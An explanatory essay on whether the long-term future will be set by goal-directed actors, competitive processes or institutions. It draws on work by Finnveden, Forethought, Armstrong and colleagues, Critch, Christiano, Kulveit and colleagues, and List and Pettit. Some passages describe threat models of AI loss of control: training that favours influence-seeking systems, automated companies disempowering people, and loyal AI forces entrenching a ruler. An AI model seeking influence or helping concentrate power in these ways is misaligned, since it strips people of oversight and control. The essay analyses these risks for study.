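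Finally, it would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, so it could watch anyone who might build weapons of mass destruction or escape into space to found a rival. The main remaining dangers would be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

Every regime so far has been far less durable than this, and Finnveden and colleagues examine why. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Its aligned AI systems also wouldn't desert a ruler as soldiers can. The evidence about ageing supports their case less well. The economist Bryan Caplan attributes most of the ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China to the succession of leaders, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that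 without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, an immortal ruler would still need protection from rebels and invaders.

All of this concerns what is possible, and people might not want such an institution. But Finnveden and colleagues give one reason to expect some kind of lasting stability. If society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, the chance that it has done so is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. The annual chance may not stay constant, and not every permanent state fulfils somebody's goal. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the long-term future will turn out, so human extinction counts, as does a scattering of space colonists that makes global coordination permanently impossible.

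### Bargains between value systems

If no actor defeats the rest, the actors' goals could still shape the future through agreements. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, considers how to make the future good, beyond avoiding extinction. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, examines whether people with different values could all get most of what they want.

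The essay argues that people are unlikely to come to share the same values, even after long reflection with superintelligent advisers, but that trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, which would give each group a future close to its ideal.

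A bargain can leave both parties much better off than a gamble for total control. Suppose one party, Near, cares only about the nearest 1% of resources, while another, Far, cares about all resources equally. If they toss a coin for total control, each has an equal chance of getting everything it wants or nothing, so each expects 50% of its ideal. If Near instead takes the nearest 1% and Far takes the rest, Near gets 100% of its ideal and Far gets 99%.

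A deal can help even when one side is much stronger. Suppose Far would win a fight 99.9% of the time. Fighting would then get it 99.9% of its ideal on average, so it would no longer give up the whole of the nearest 1%, but it would still gain by giving up less than a tenth of that region. If Near values every part of the region equally, it could get almost 10% of its ideal, compared with 0.1% on average from a fight.

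If both parties care about all resources equally and want to use them in incompatible ways, an even split gives each 50%, which is no better than the coin toss. Forethought expects small gains in such cases unless the same resources can serve both sides. For example, a society whose members were both blissful and wise might suit both a party that values bliss and one that values wisdom. People whose views seem close can make poor trading partners. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

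In these examples, the parties have equal power and the same resources are at stake. The examples differ only in the parties' goals, yet the results range from 50% for each party to 100% for one and 99% for the other. A description of the process that leaves out goals can't explain that difference.

The deal between Near and Far depends on stable goals, enforceable agreements and the absence of threats. If Near later comes to care about distant galaxies, it will want to renegotiate. And once Far has 99% of everything, it could seize the rest. Forethought expects superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the parties could jointly design an AI system whose goal is the compromise, then give it enough military power to enforce the terms.

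Threats may be harder to deal with. Everything Near values is in one small region, so Far could threaten to wreck it unless Near hands over half. Far would lose little by carrying out the threat, because it owns nothing there. Forethought warns that, on views that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, even a small share of resources spent carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. The essay doesn't offer a solution, and it describes its own discussion of threats as brief.

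### Deriving a race from goals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the goals of competing teams to explain a race in which everyone cuts corners on safety, even though such a race looks like a natural subject for a process description. In the paper's model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

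Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by $\varepsilon$. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

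$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and $e = \mu = 1$, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%, although no team wants a disaster.

Teams that know more take greater risks. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but it can't afford complete safety if its lead is small, because the runner-up would then find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\mu = 1$, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

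| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a higher $\mu$, because capability then matters more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is high. With enmity $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams but 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

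In the model, every reckless choice follows from a team's goals and beliefs, so competitive pressure is compatible with an agent description. Someone who prefers process descriptions could reasonably cite the model too. The teams have identical goals, so swapping their staff would change nothing, and the results depend heavily on how many teams there are and what they know. But a description without goals would omit enmity, which matters because if the teams didn't care who won and knew nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster would be zero however many of them raced. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams as well as merging them. They don't fit the model to any real race, so it can be used to identify changes that would help but not to estimate how dangerous a particular race is.

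### Actors who fall short of the model

People rarely have one stable goal, and even when they do, they are rarely free to pursue it. Forethought concedes that people today are better described as liking various things, including their own power, and wanting more of them. A chief executive may want to slow down a race but know that the board would replace her if she did. Supporters of the view reply that actors will come closer to the model of goal-directed actors as they become richer, more capable and less dependent on others.

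The argument about wealth is that people run out of uses for some goods before others. Suppose a woman's satisfaction from spending $x$ on comfort and $y$ on owning galaxies is $100 \ln x + y$. Another unit spent on comfort adds about $100/x$, while a unit spent on galaxies always adds 1, so she spends only on comfort until $x$ reaches 100. With a budget of 50, she buys no galaxies, and an observer wouldn't guess that she wants them. With a budget of 10,000, she spends 99% of it on galaxies, so an observer who knew only that she wanted them could predict almost all her spending. Great wealth needn't make her generous, though. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn each year, and takes this as weak evidence that more wealth won't make people much more altruistic.

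Goals should also describe actors better as those actors become more capable. Bostrom points out that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means would serve its goals, and designers might be able to give an AI system a single aim that it holds more consistently than any human would. Whether existing AI systems have stable goals at all is a question for experiments. Concentrated power would remove many of the outside constraints on what actors do. A company without competitors can slow down without losing its market, and a ruler whose army and civil service consist of loyal AI systems doesn't have to keep generals and officials happy.

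This reply is persuasive about an actor that has already reached such a position, but it leaves open which actor will get there and what it will want by then. If companies must adopt whatever aims help them grow, competition may have shaped the winner's goals before anyone wins. People might also lose control without any single actor taking it, as in one of the scenarios in Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. Forethought itself allows that evolutionary forces might determine the long-term future even if nearly everyone had the same moral view. Someone who accepts Finnveden and colleagues' argument can reply that timing then matters a great deal, since an actor that ended the competition early could keep goals that further competition would have eliminated.

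## The view that the future is decided by competition, incentives and selection

Supporters of this view doubt that any actor will end the competition early. They accept that people, firms and states have goals, but think that actors whose goals put them at a disadvantage will lose money, territory or followers to rivals whose goals don't. They therefore expect that, given enough time, much the same world would result whoever was in charge at the start.

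### A lake that nobody wants to pollute

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom explained why a singleton might be needed to end the competition. He pointed out that evolution has no built-in tendency to preserve what people value. Humour, art and play take time and energy, and humans may have them only because they once helped our ancestors win mates or allies. If future minds could copy and edit themselves, those that cut out everything except productive work might multiply faster than the rest. The result could be a rich, technically advanced civilisation in which nobody enjoys anything and perhaps nobody is conscious.

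That scenario requires minds that reproduce. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion without that assumption in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), where he asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his off, he earns $999 and each of the others earns $699. Whatever the others do, switching off a filter saves its owner $300 and costs him $1, so sooner or later all the owners switch theirs off.

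New owners wouldn't clean up the lake unless they cared about something besides money or could hold one another to an agreement. These farmers know what they are doing, so the example is about incentives. Selection would make things worse, because a farmer who runs his filter out of conscience earns $300 a month less than his neighbours and may eventually have to sell his farm to one of them.

### When competition overrides choice

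A historian could object that the archives show only people making decisions, not competition. *On Technological Determinism* (2015), by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, addresses this dispute. Writers such as Langdon Winner had described technology as a force with its own direction. Later historians and sociologists studied how particular inventions came about, found rival designs and dead ends, and concluded that people had been making choices throughout.

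Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, because people tend to find choices when they study a few years closely and trends when they survey several centuries. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared the debate to one among scientists who study waves. Some explain waves by the wind and others by stones that people throw into the water. Then someone notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but has no idea how the Moon could move it. The others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, though they could fairly ask for a mechanism.

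Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition shapes history. Most groups can ignore a new technology at first. Once one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the rest have to follow or lose resources to that group. Opponents of determinism often said that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. According to Dafoe, Japan eventually forgot how to make them. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. About fifteen years later, a new government was setting out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The argument still works if Japan kept more guns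 than Dafoe suggests, because steam and heavy cannon were what mattered in 1853.

Competition overrides a group's choice only if the technology it rejects brings real wealth or power and someone who has adopted that technology can reach the group. Japan could go its own way for two centuries because an island is hard to invade. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that it would have had the same freedom on the steppes of Asia. Even when both conditions hold, the process can be slow. Britain kept its small local power stations, which suited its preference for local democracy, until a world war made them too costly. Dafoe's article says this was the First World War, while the interview says it was the Second. Dafoe also says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though politicians can still win support for reforms by warning of a rival.

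*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), by Guive Assadi, asks whether these conditions will hold in the long run. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government might prevent such a future. Technology that made defence much easier than attack might also prevent it, because every country would then be as safe as Japan was before Perry.

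Competition can influence decisions without any fighting, because people anticipate it. A government may modernise its army for fear of an invasion that never comes, just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for planes to crash. This makes Dafoe's theory hard to test because, as he admits, an ideology of military greatness could explain the government's decision equally well. Dafoe still thinks individuals matter. He told 80,000 Hours that in a crisis a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few people, and that this was one reason he went to advise the heads of DeepMind.

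### Harm without a culprit

After a disaster, people usually look for someone who did wrong or something that broke. Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that people discussed AI in the same way, sorting its dangers into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, which comes from the relationships between actors, such as rivalry or distrust.

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons, each threatening to destroy the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In another, officials watch the screens and have public orders to retaliate. One day a system malfunctions, and in both versions everyone dies. Better sensors would make such an accident less likely, but the malfunction was fatal only because the countries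 had been threatening each other with annihilation, and having officials watch the screens didn't remove that threat.

Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes how AI could worsen a familiar kind of structural problem. Developers train AI systems by trial and error, which works best when success is easy to measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to reduce crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Each organisation that uses such systems gets more of what it measures, and people gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they care about but can't measure. In Christiano's other scenario, training unintentionally favours systems that seek influence, because seeking influence often leads to good scores. Selection would then have produced actors with goals, and describing events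 in terms of agents might predict them better from that point on.

### The walk to the restaurant and the Production Web

Critch coined the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His simplest example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route and the rest follow, and who is in front can change along the way.

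His main example is the story of the automating companies, which he calls the Production Web and tells in several versions. In version 1a, technology companies sell software that does a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. The most automated companies start to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced almost all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that they are doing harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

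The other versions change who does what:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work software takes over first | Managers | Engineers | Managers |
| What happens to the banks | Companies bypass them with digital currencies | As in 1a | Some automate themselves and keep the business |
| What governments do | Lose track of the companies, whose payments leave no paper trail | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but strict countries relax their rules or fall behind |
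| What happens to people | They lose control and die out | They lose control and die out | They lose control and die out |

Critch explains the constant last row by a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does when a room cools. Here the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A company that keeps its human managers works more slowly, loses orders to faster companies and produces a shrinking share of the economy's output, so the economy keeps moving towards automation. The same happens to a slow bank or a strict country. Once we have identified the loop, we can predict that machines will replace people without knowing whether managers or engineers will go first. We also know where to intervene, since weakening the loop would affect all three versions at once.

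The three versions illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it, because Critch wrote all three endings. He suggests that if readers find the stories easy to imagine, it is probably because the market forces in them seem realistic. That is fair, but realistic forces can still be too weak to produce those endings. Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman questioned whether well-informed actors would let such a process run to the end.

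An agent-agnostic process can still depend on goals. The group would walk to the restaurant under a different leader, but not if everyone lost their appetite. Similarly, the Production Web doesn't depend on which company automates first, but it does depend on companies wanting to produce more, or on the ones that don't going out of business.

Critch does not describe such processes as agents or as necessarily bad. He notes that an agent could be defined loosely enough to include a process that runs across several people or companies and keeps working when someone interferes with one of them. But he thinks this would be more confusing than useful, and he is content to use the agent and process descriptions side by side. He also endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a market in which regulators compete to find ways of controlling AI risks. Such a market would also be a robust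 process, and it would protect people.

### Losing influence gradually

Critch's stories are mainly about companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to culture and the state. They think all three serve human interests fairly well today, largely because none of them can function without people. People also steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work and thought matters more. They think we overlook this need because we have never seen a society without it.

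About 60% of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending is equal to about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose business to companies that don't. AI systems are also easy to copy, and employers don't have to pay them a minimum wage or make social security contributions for them. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives companies another reason to automate. As wages shrink, companies' incentives shift from making things for people to making things for other automated companies.

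Wages might be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. People might also live comfortably throughout, on investments or government payments, while losing their say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford to live.

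Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a contest between ideas and practices that spread from person to person. Harmful ones have often spread, but the harm was limited because an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create and pass on ideas without people. A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

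States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats its citizens too badly risks losing both their taxes and its army. AI could supply the revenue and staff the police, and it could predict unrest early enough for the police to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state in this position with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. The comparison supports the idea that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens, but it doesn't show that this is inevitable, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

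Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between companies, the state and voters can do harm as easily as it can help the state restrain companies and voters restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes. Companies that profit from AI could do the same, and the laws they obtained would increase their profits further.

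Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. Suppose that wages have collapsed, so the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can afford to buy things again, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs their support. Or, if people worried about AI propaganda ask the state to control it, the state gains more influence over what voters believe. Giving voters more power over the state would help with that, but it would also leave government more exposed to the ways AI has changed the culture.

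In this account, each AI system may do exactly what its user asks, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They suggest measuring the problem as it develops, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, but they don't think anyone has a plausible plan for stopping it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI dangers by their causes, also describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent responsible. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after AI systems are in use, by controlling how society adopts them and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

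### Would people put up with it?

In these scenarios, people lose their jobs, their political influence and finally their livelihoods without much of a fight. Jedlička (2026) finds this implausible in *Why do we need social singularity?* He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described how many smaller harms from AI could add up until society collapses. He argues that both accounts include only reinforcing feedback, in which each change strengthens the next, and no feedback that would slow the process.

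He thinks they leave out interpretation, for one thing. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Reactions to AI will similarly depend on what people believe about it. When a company dismisses workers, whether the public thinks AI was the reason may matter more than whether it was.

Jedlička also expects organised conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. But people whose jobs depend on AI companies would have reason to defend those companies, and so might people attached to AI companions. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its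 stronger protection for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States, so he doubts that any loss of influence would be the same everywhere.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to anticipated AI become strong enough to change how AI develops. The technological singularity, by contrast, is a hypothetical threshold in AI itself. If enough people believed this threshold was near, they might prevent anyone from reaching it, making the prediction self-defeating.

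Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that slows the process but fades as automation advances, so the charge that nothing slows it down is only partly fair to them. They discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They argue that AI weakens each of these methods. For example, strikers have little leverage over an employer who can replace them with software, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters have hardly any money.

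They don't work out whether people would act before it faded. A general strike could shut down an economy in which machines did a tenth of the work, but perhaps not one in which they did nine-tenths. If wages rise at first, as in their model, people may not be angry until it is too late. Jedlička's strongest point is that people can react to what they expect, so they might act while their work still mattered.

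His historical examples support him less well. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and textile manufacturers went on to use power looms. He also cites the Gauge Act of 1846, in which Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over the width of their tracks, as a political decision that steered a whole industry. The decision mattered a great deal to the companies, but it determined what kind of railways Britain would have rather than whether it would have them. Dafoe would expect this pattern, in which people choose the details and competition drives the broad trend. The differences between countries might not last either, if those with strict rules fall behind as they do in version 1c. Whether they fall behind depends on whether countries with looser rules can put real pressure on them.

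Jedlička doesn't claim to have a predictive model. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

Much of the process view survives his critique. He gives no reason to think that the incentives to automate will disappear, or that states and companies will go on serving people they no longer need. Many of his own mechanisms are also processes, since a bank run or a wave of strikes doesn't depend on which people take part. His critique does undermine the forecast of a smooth decline that meets little resistance and is the same in every country. It also shows that rules and rewards are sometimes not enough to predict how a process will turn out. Two banks can have the same finances and offer the same terms, yet only one fails, because their customers believe different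 things.

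## The view that institutions are agents themselves

Some philosophers think certain institutions are agents themselves, as well as part of the conditions in which people act. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can form judgements and goals that differ from those of its members, and can act on them. If they are right, a forecaster may need to know the goals of a company or state, even when nobody inside it shares them.

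### What a group needs

List and Pettit apply the same three conditions for agency to groups as to people, animals and robots. An agent has representations of how things are that respond to evidence, it has purposes, and it acts in ways that would serve those purposes if its representations were right. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It has to notice which bottles are on their side, then adjust its grip to their size, shape and distance. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit doesn't count it as an agent because it copes with only one simple kind of change.

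People can act together without meeting these conditions. Suppose strangers on a beach see a child drowning and form a human chain to reach her. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff. That would have depended on what each person suggested. A company or a church has procedures for making new plans, and these usually determine what it would do in a different situation, even after some of its members have left.

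The members of a group agent have to go along with those procedures knowingly, but not necessarily gladly. Pettit counts as members even workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. The group also needs what he calls a voice, a person or procedure whose statements settle what the group thinks and wants. Thomas Hobbes thought a majority vote could provide one, but Pettit argues that it can't, at least if the members vote on every question separately.

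### Three directors and an oven

Suppose the three directors of a bakery chain consider whether sales will rise next year ("p"), whether the chain will need a second oven if sales rise ("if p then q"), and whether it will need a second oven ("q"). They vote as follows:

| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
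| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. B expects higher sales but thinks the old oven can cope, while C expects no rise but thinks the old oven couldn't cope with one. Yet the majority holds that sales will rise, that a rise would require a second oven, and that the chain won't need one. These three judgements contradict one another, so the chain couldn't act on all of them. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because the group may have to choose between following its members on each question and being rational as a whole.

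Each director can hold any of four consistent sets of views on these propositions. The majority would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time if each set were equally likely. List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on a set of connected propositions like this one if it accepts any consistent views the members may have, counts the members equally, and settles every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

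One solution is a premise-based procedure, in which the directors vote only on "p" and "if p then q", and the board accepts whatever follows. Both premises pass by two votes to one, so the board concludes that the chain needs a second oven, although two of the three directors think it doesn't. With more premises, the board can reach a conclusion that every director rejects. Suppose it will open a new shop if and only if the site is good, the rent is fair and staff are available, and each director doubts a different one of these. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the company opens the shop, although all three directors think it shouldn't.

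Pettit also describes a more flexible method. The members vote on each question in turn and compare the result with their earlier votes. If it clashes, they discuss which judgement to give up. The three directors could restore consistency by dropping any one of their judgements, so the votes alone don't determine what the board will think. But whichever one they drop, the board will hold a view that most of its members reject. This is what Pettit means by a group having a mind of its own.

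### Preferences that go round in circles

The directors' problem concerned judgements about facts. Groups can have a similar problem with preferences, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three parties of equal size have to choose between a railway, new hospitals and a tax cut:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | Railway | Hospitals | Tax cut |
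| Party 2 | Hospitals | Tax cut | Railway |
| Party 3 | Tax cut | Railway | Hospitals |

Two parties out of three prefer the railway to hospitals, two prefer hospitals to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the railway. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to assign the railway a higher number than hospitals, hospitals a higher number than the tax cut, and the tax cut a higher number than the railway. If parliament compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. An observer who attributed a goal to this parliament would be describing the choices of whoever sets the agenda.

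Cycles like this aren't inevitable. If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle arises in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or just under 6%. No cycle can arise if the options lie along a line, such as low, medium and high spending, and an odd number of voters each prefer options closer to their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then wins.

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other voting rule would avoid the problem. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever every member does, that its ranking of two options depend only on how the members rank those two, and that there be no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences always become the group's. Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all of these requirements.

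Arrow's theorem still allows a state to have a utility function. A cabinet can draw up a consistent ranking and follow it for years. But no rule that meets Arrow's conditions can guarantee such a ranking whatever the citizens prefer. Two states with identical citizens could therefore have different goals if their constitutions differ. The theorem also assumes that voters reveal only the order of their preferences. A government that knew how strongly each citizen felt about each option could turn those feelings into scores and add them up, though it would first have to decide how to compare one citizen's scale with another's.

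### An economy is not one big consumer

Economists often model all the households in a country as a single "representative" consumer who maximises one utility function. Alan Kirman attacked this practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He argued that even if every individual is perfectly rational, their combined purchases need not look like the choices of any rational individual.

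A small example shows how this can happen. Anna and Ben each have $12 a week to spend on coffee and buns. Anna wants six coffees before anything else and spends what is left on buns. Ben wants six buns first and spends what is left on coffee. They buy the following in two weeks with different prices:

| | Coffee $2, bun $1 | Coffee $1, bun $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 coffees | 6 coffees, 3 buns |
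| Ben | 3 coffees, 6 buns | 6 buns |
| Total | 9 coffees, 6 buns | 6 coffees, 9 buns |

Suppose a single consumer bought the totals, spending $24 each week. In the first week, she chose nine coffees and six buns, although six coffees and nine buns would have cost only $21. In the second week, she bought six coffees and nine buns, although her first week's combination would now have cost only $21. Nobody who prefers more to less could make both choices with stable preferences. She also buys more coffee when it is expensive. Anna and Ben are each consistent, but no such preferences could explain their combined purchases.

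Kirman thought the representative consumer deserved "a decent burial". He drew on results from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu, who showed that the assumption of rational consumers places almost no restriction on how total demand in an economy responds to prices. He also described a case in which the representative consumer prefers one of two situations, although every real consumer prefers the other. A government that relied on the model to choose policies that would help people could then make everyone worse off.

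The shortcut works under special conditions. If everyone would divide an extra dollar between goods in the same way, total demand doesn't depend on who receives it and behaves like one person's demand. Anna would spend an extra dollar on buns and Ben would spend it on coffee, so the shortcut fails for them. Even when a representative consumer fits past data well, redistributing income can change total demand without changing anyone's preferences. A forecaster who treats an economy as an agent with one utility function would have to explain this shift in demand as a change in the economy's preferences.

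### Is there anything besides the members?

Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, accepts that we talk about companies as if they had minds, but argues that only the people involved have beliefs and goals. On his account, an institutional role such as treasurer gives its holder certain powers because other people accept that it does, and she exercises those powers through her own intentional actions. When we say that a company sold a factory, we mean roughly that some people voted, another signed a contract and everyone involved recognised their authority. The company may outlast all of them because others will take over the same roles.

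Pettit (2014) had already responded to views of this kind in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*. He rejects three ways of denying that group agents are real: treating talk about them as metaphor, attributing their agency to certain individuals, and claiming that social theory can do without them. The oven example shows why we can't simply assign the board's view to individuals. The board holds that the chain needs a new oven, but two of the three directors disagree, so we can't learn the board's view by asking the directors about the oven. We have to know what they think about other questions and how the board combines their answers.

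Ludwig can accept all of that. The directors adopted the procedure, they know what it implies, and one of them places the order. Anyone who knew the procedure and how the directors voted on the premises could work out the rest. Pettit himself says that the members of a group agent remain in charge of it. The two philosophers could therefore agree on everything that happens in the boardroom and still disagree about whether the board has a belief. A forecaster's concern is whether attributing a belief helps with prediction. A forecaster who says the company believes it needs an oven can predict that it will ask for quotes, apply for a loan and clear some floor space, and the same reasoning may still work after two directors retire.

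Lars Moen doubts that treating an institution as an agent helps as much as this suggests. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) disputes List and Pettit's claim that group agents are real, and Moen argues elsewhere that List and Pettit underestimate what happens when members act strategically. Suppose Director B sees that the premise-based procedure will lead the board to buy an oven. He expects sales to rise, but he doesn't want to waste money on one, so he votes against the sales forecast. The forecast now fails by two votes to one, and the board doesn't buy the oven. Its official view is that sales won't rise, which two of its three directors believe to be false. Nobody could have predicted this from the company's beliefs and goals without knowing what B wanted.

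That objection is serious for a board of three in which one vote can change the result. It may be weaker for a large organisation with fixed routines, where few people can foresee how their reports will affect a decision. The answer also depends on how others treat the organisation. Tollefsen (2025), in *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, argues that attributing beliefs to an institution both describes it and pressures it to behave like something that has beliefs.

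Her example is the Bank of New England. American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Three tellers cashed separate cheques for one customer, each for less than that amount but together for more. The tellers didn't know the total, and their supervisor knew the rule but not the transactions. The court acquitted the employees but convicted the bank, on the grounds that it had the combined knowledge of its staff. It had been a stretch to say that a bank knew something none of its employees knew, but the ruling gave banks good reason to make it true. According to Tollefsen, most banks now use software that adds up such transactions.

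### A firm, a state, a market and humanity

Of the four, a well-run firm most clearly meets the conditions. It collects sales figures and revises its forecasts, its board sets targets, and its officers act on them. It can also commit itself. People who don't do what they said they wanted can plead that they misjudged their own feelings. Pettit points out that a firm can't use this excuse, because it forms an intention by officially stating it. The firm can still change its mind, but if it has enough to gain from being trusted, it can promise not to. The bargains between powerful actors that Forethought describes would depend on such commitments.

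But a firm may also be someone's tool. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, observes that owners create companies for a set purpose and break them up when they stop serving it. He argues that List and Pettit's theory gives no way to distinguish a company that controls its own actions from one that a rogue member has hijacked for his own ends. A forecaster would want to know which it was, because a hijacked firm will change course when the hijacker leaves, while a firm that follows its own procedures may not.

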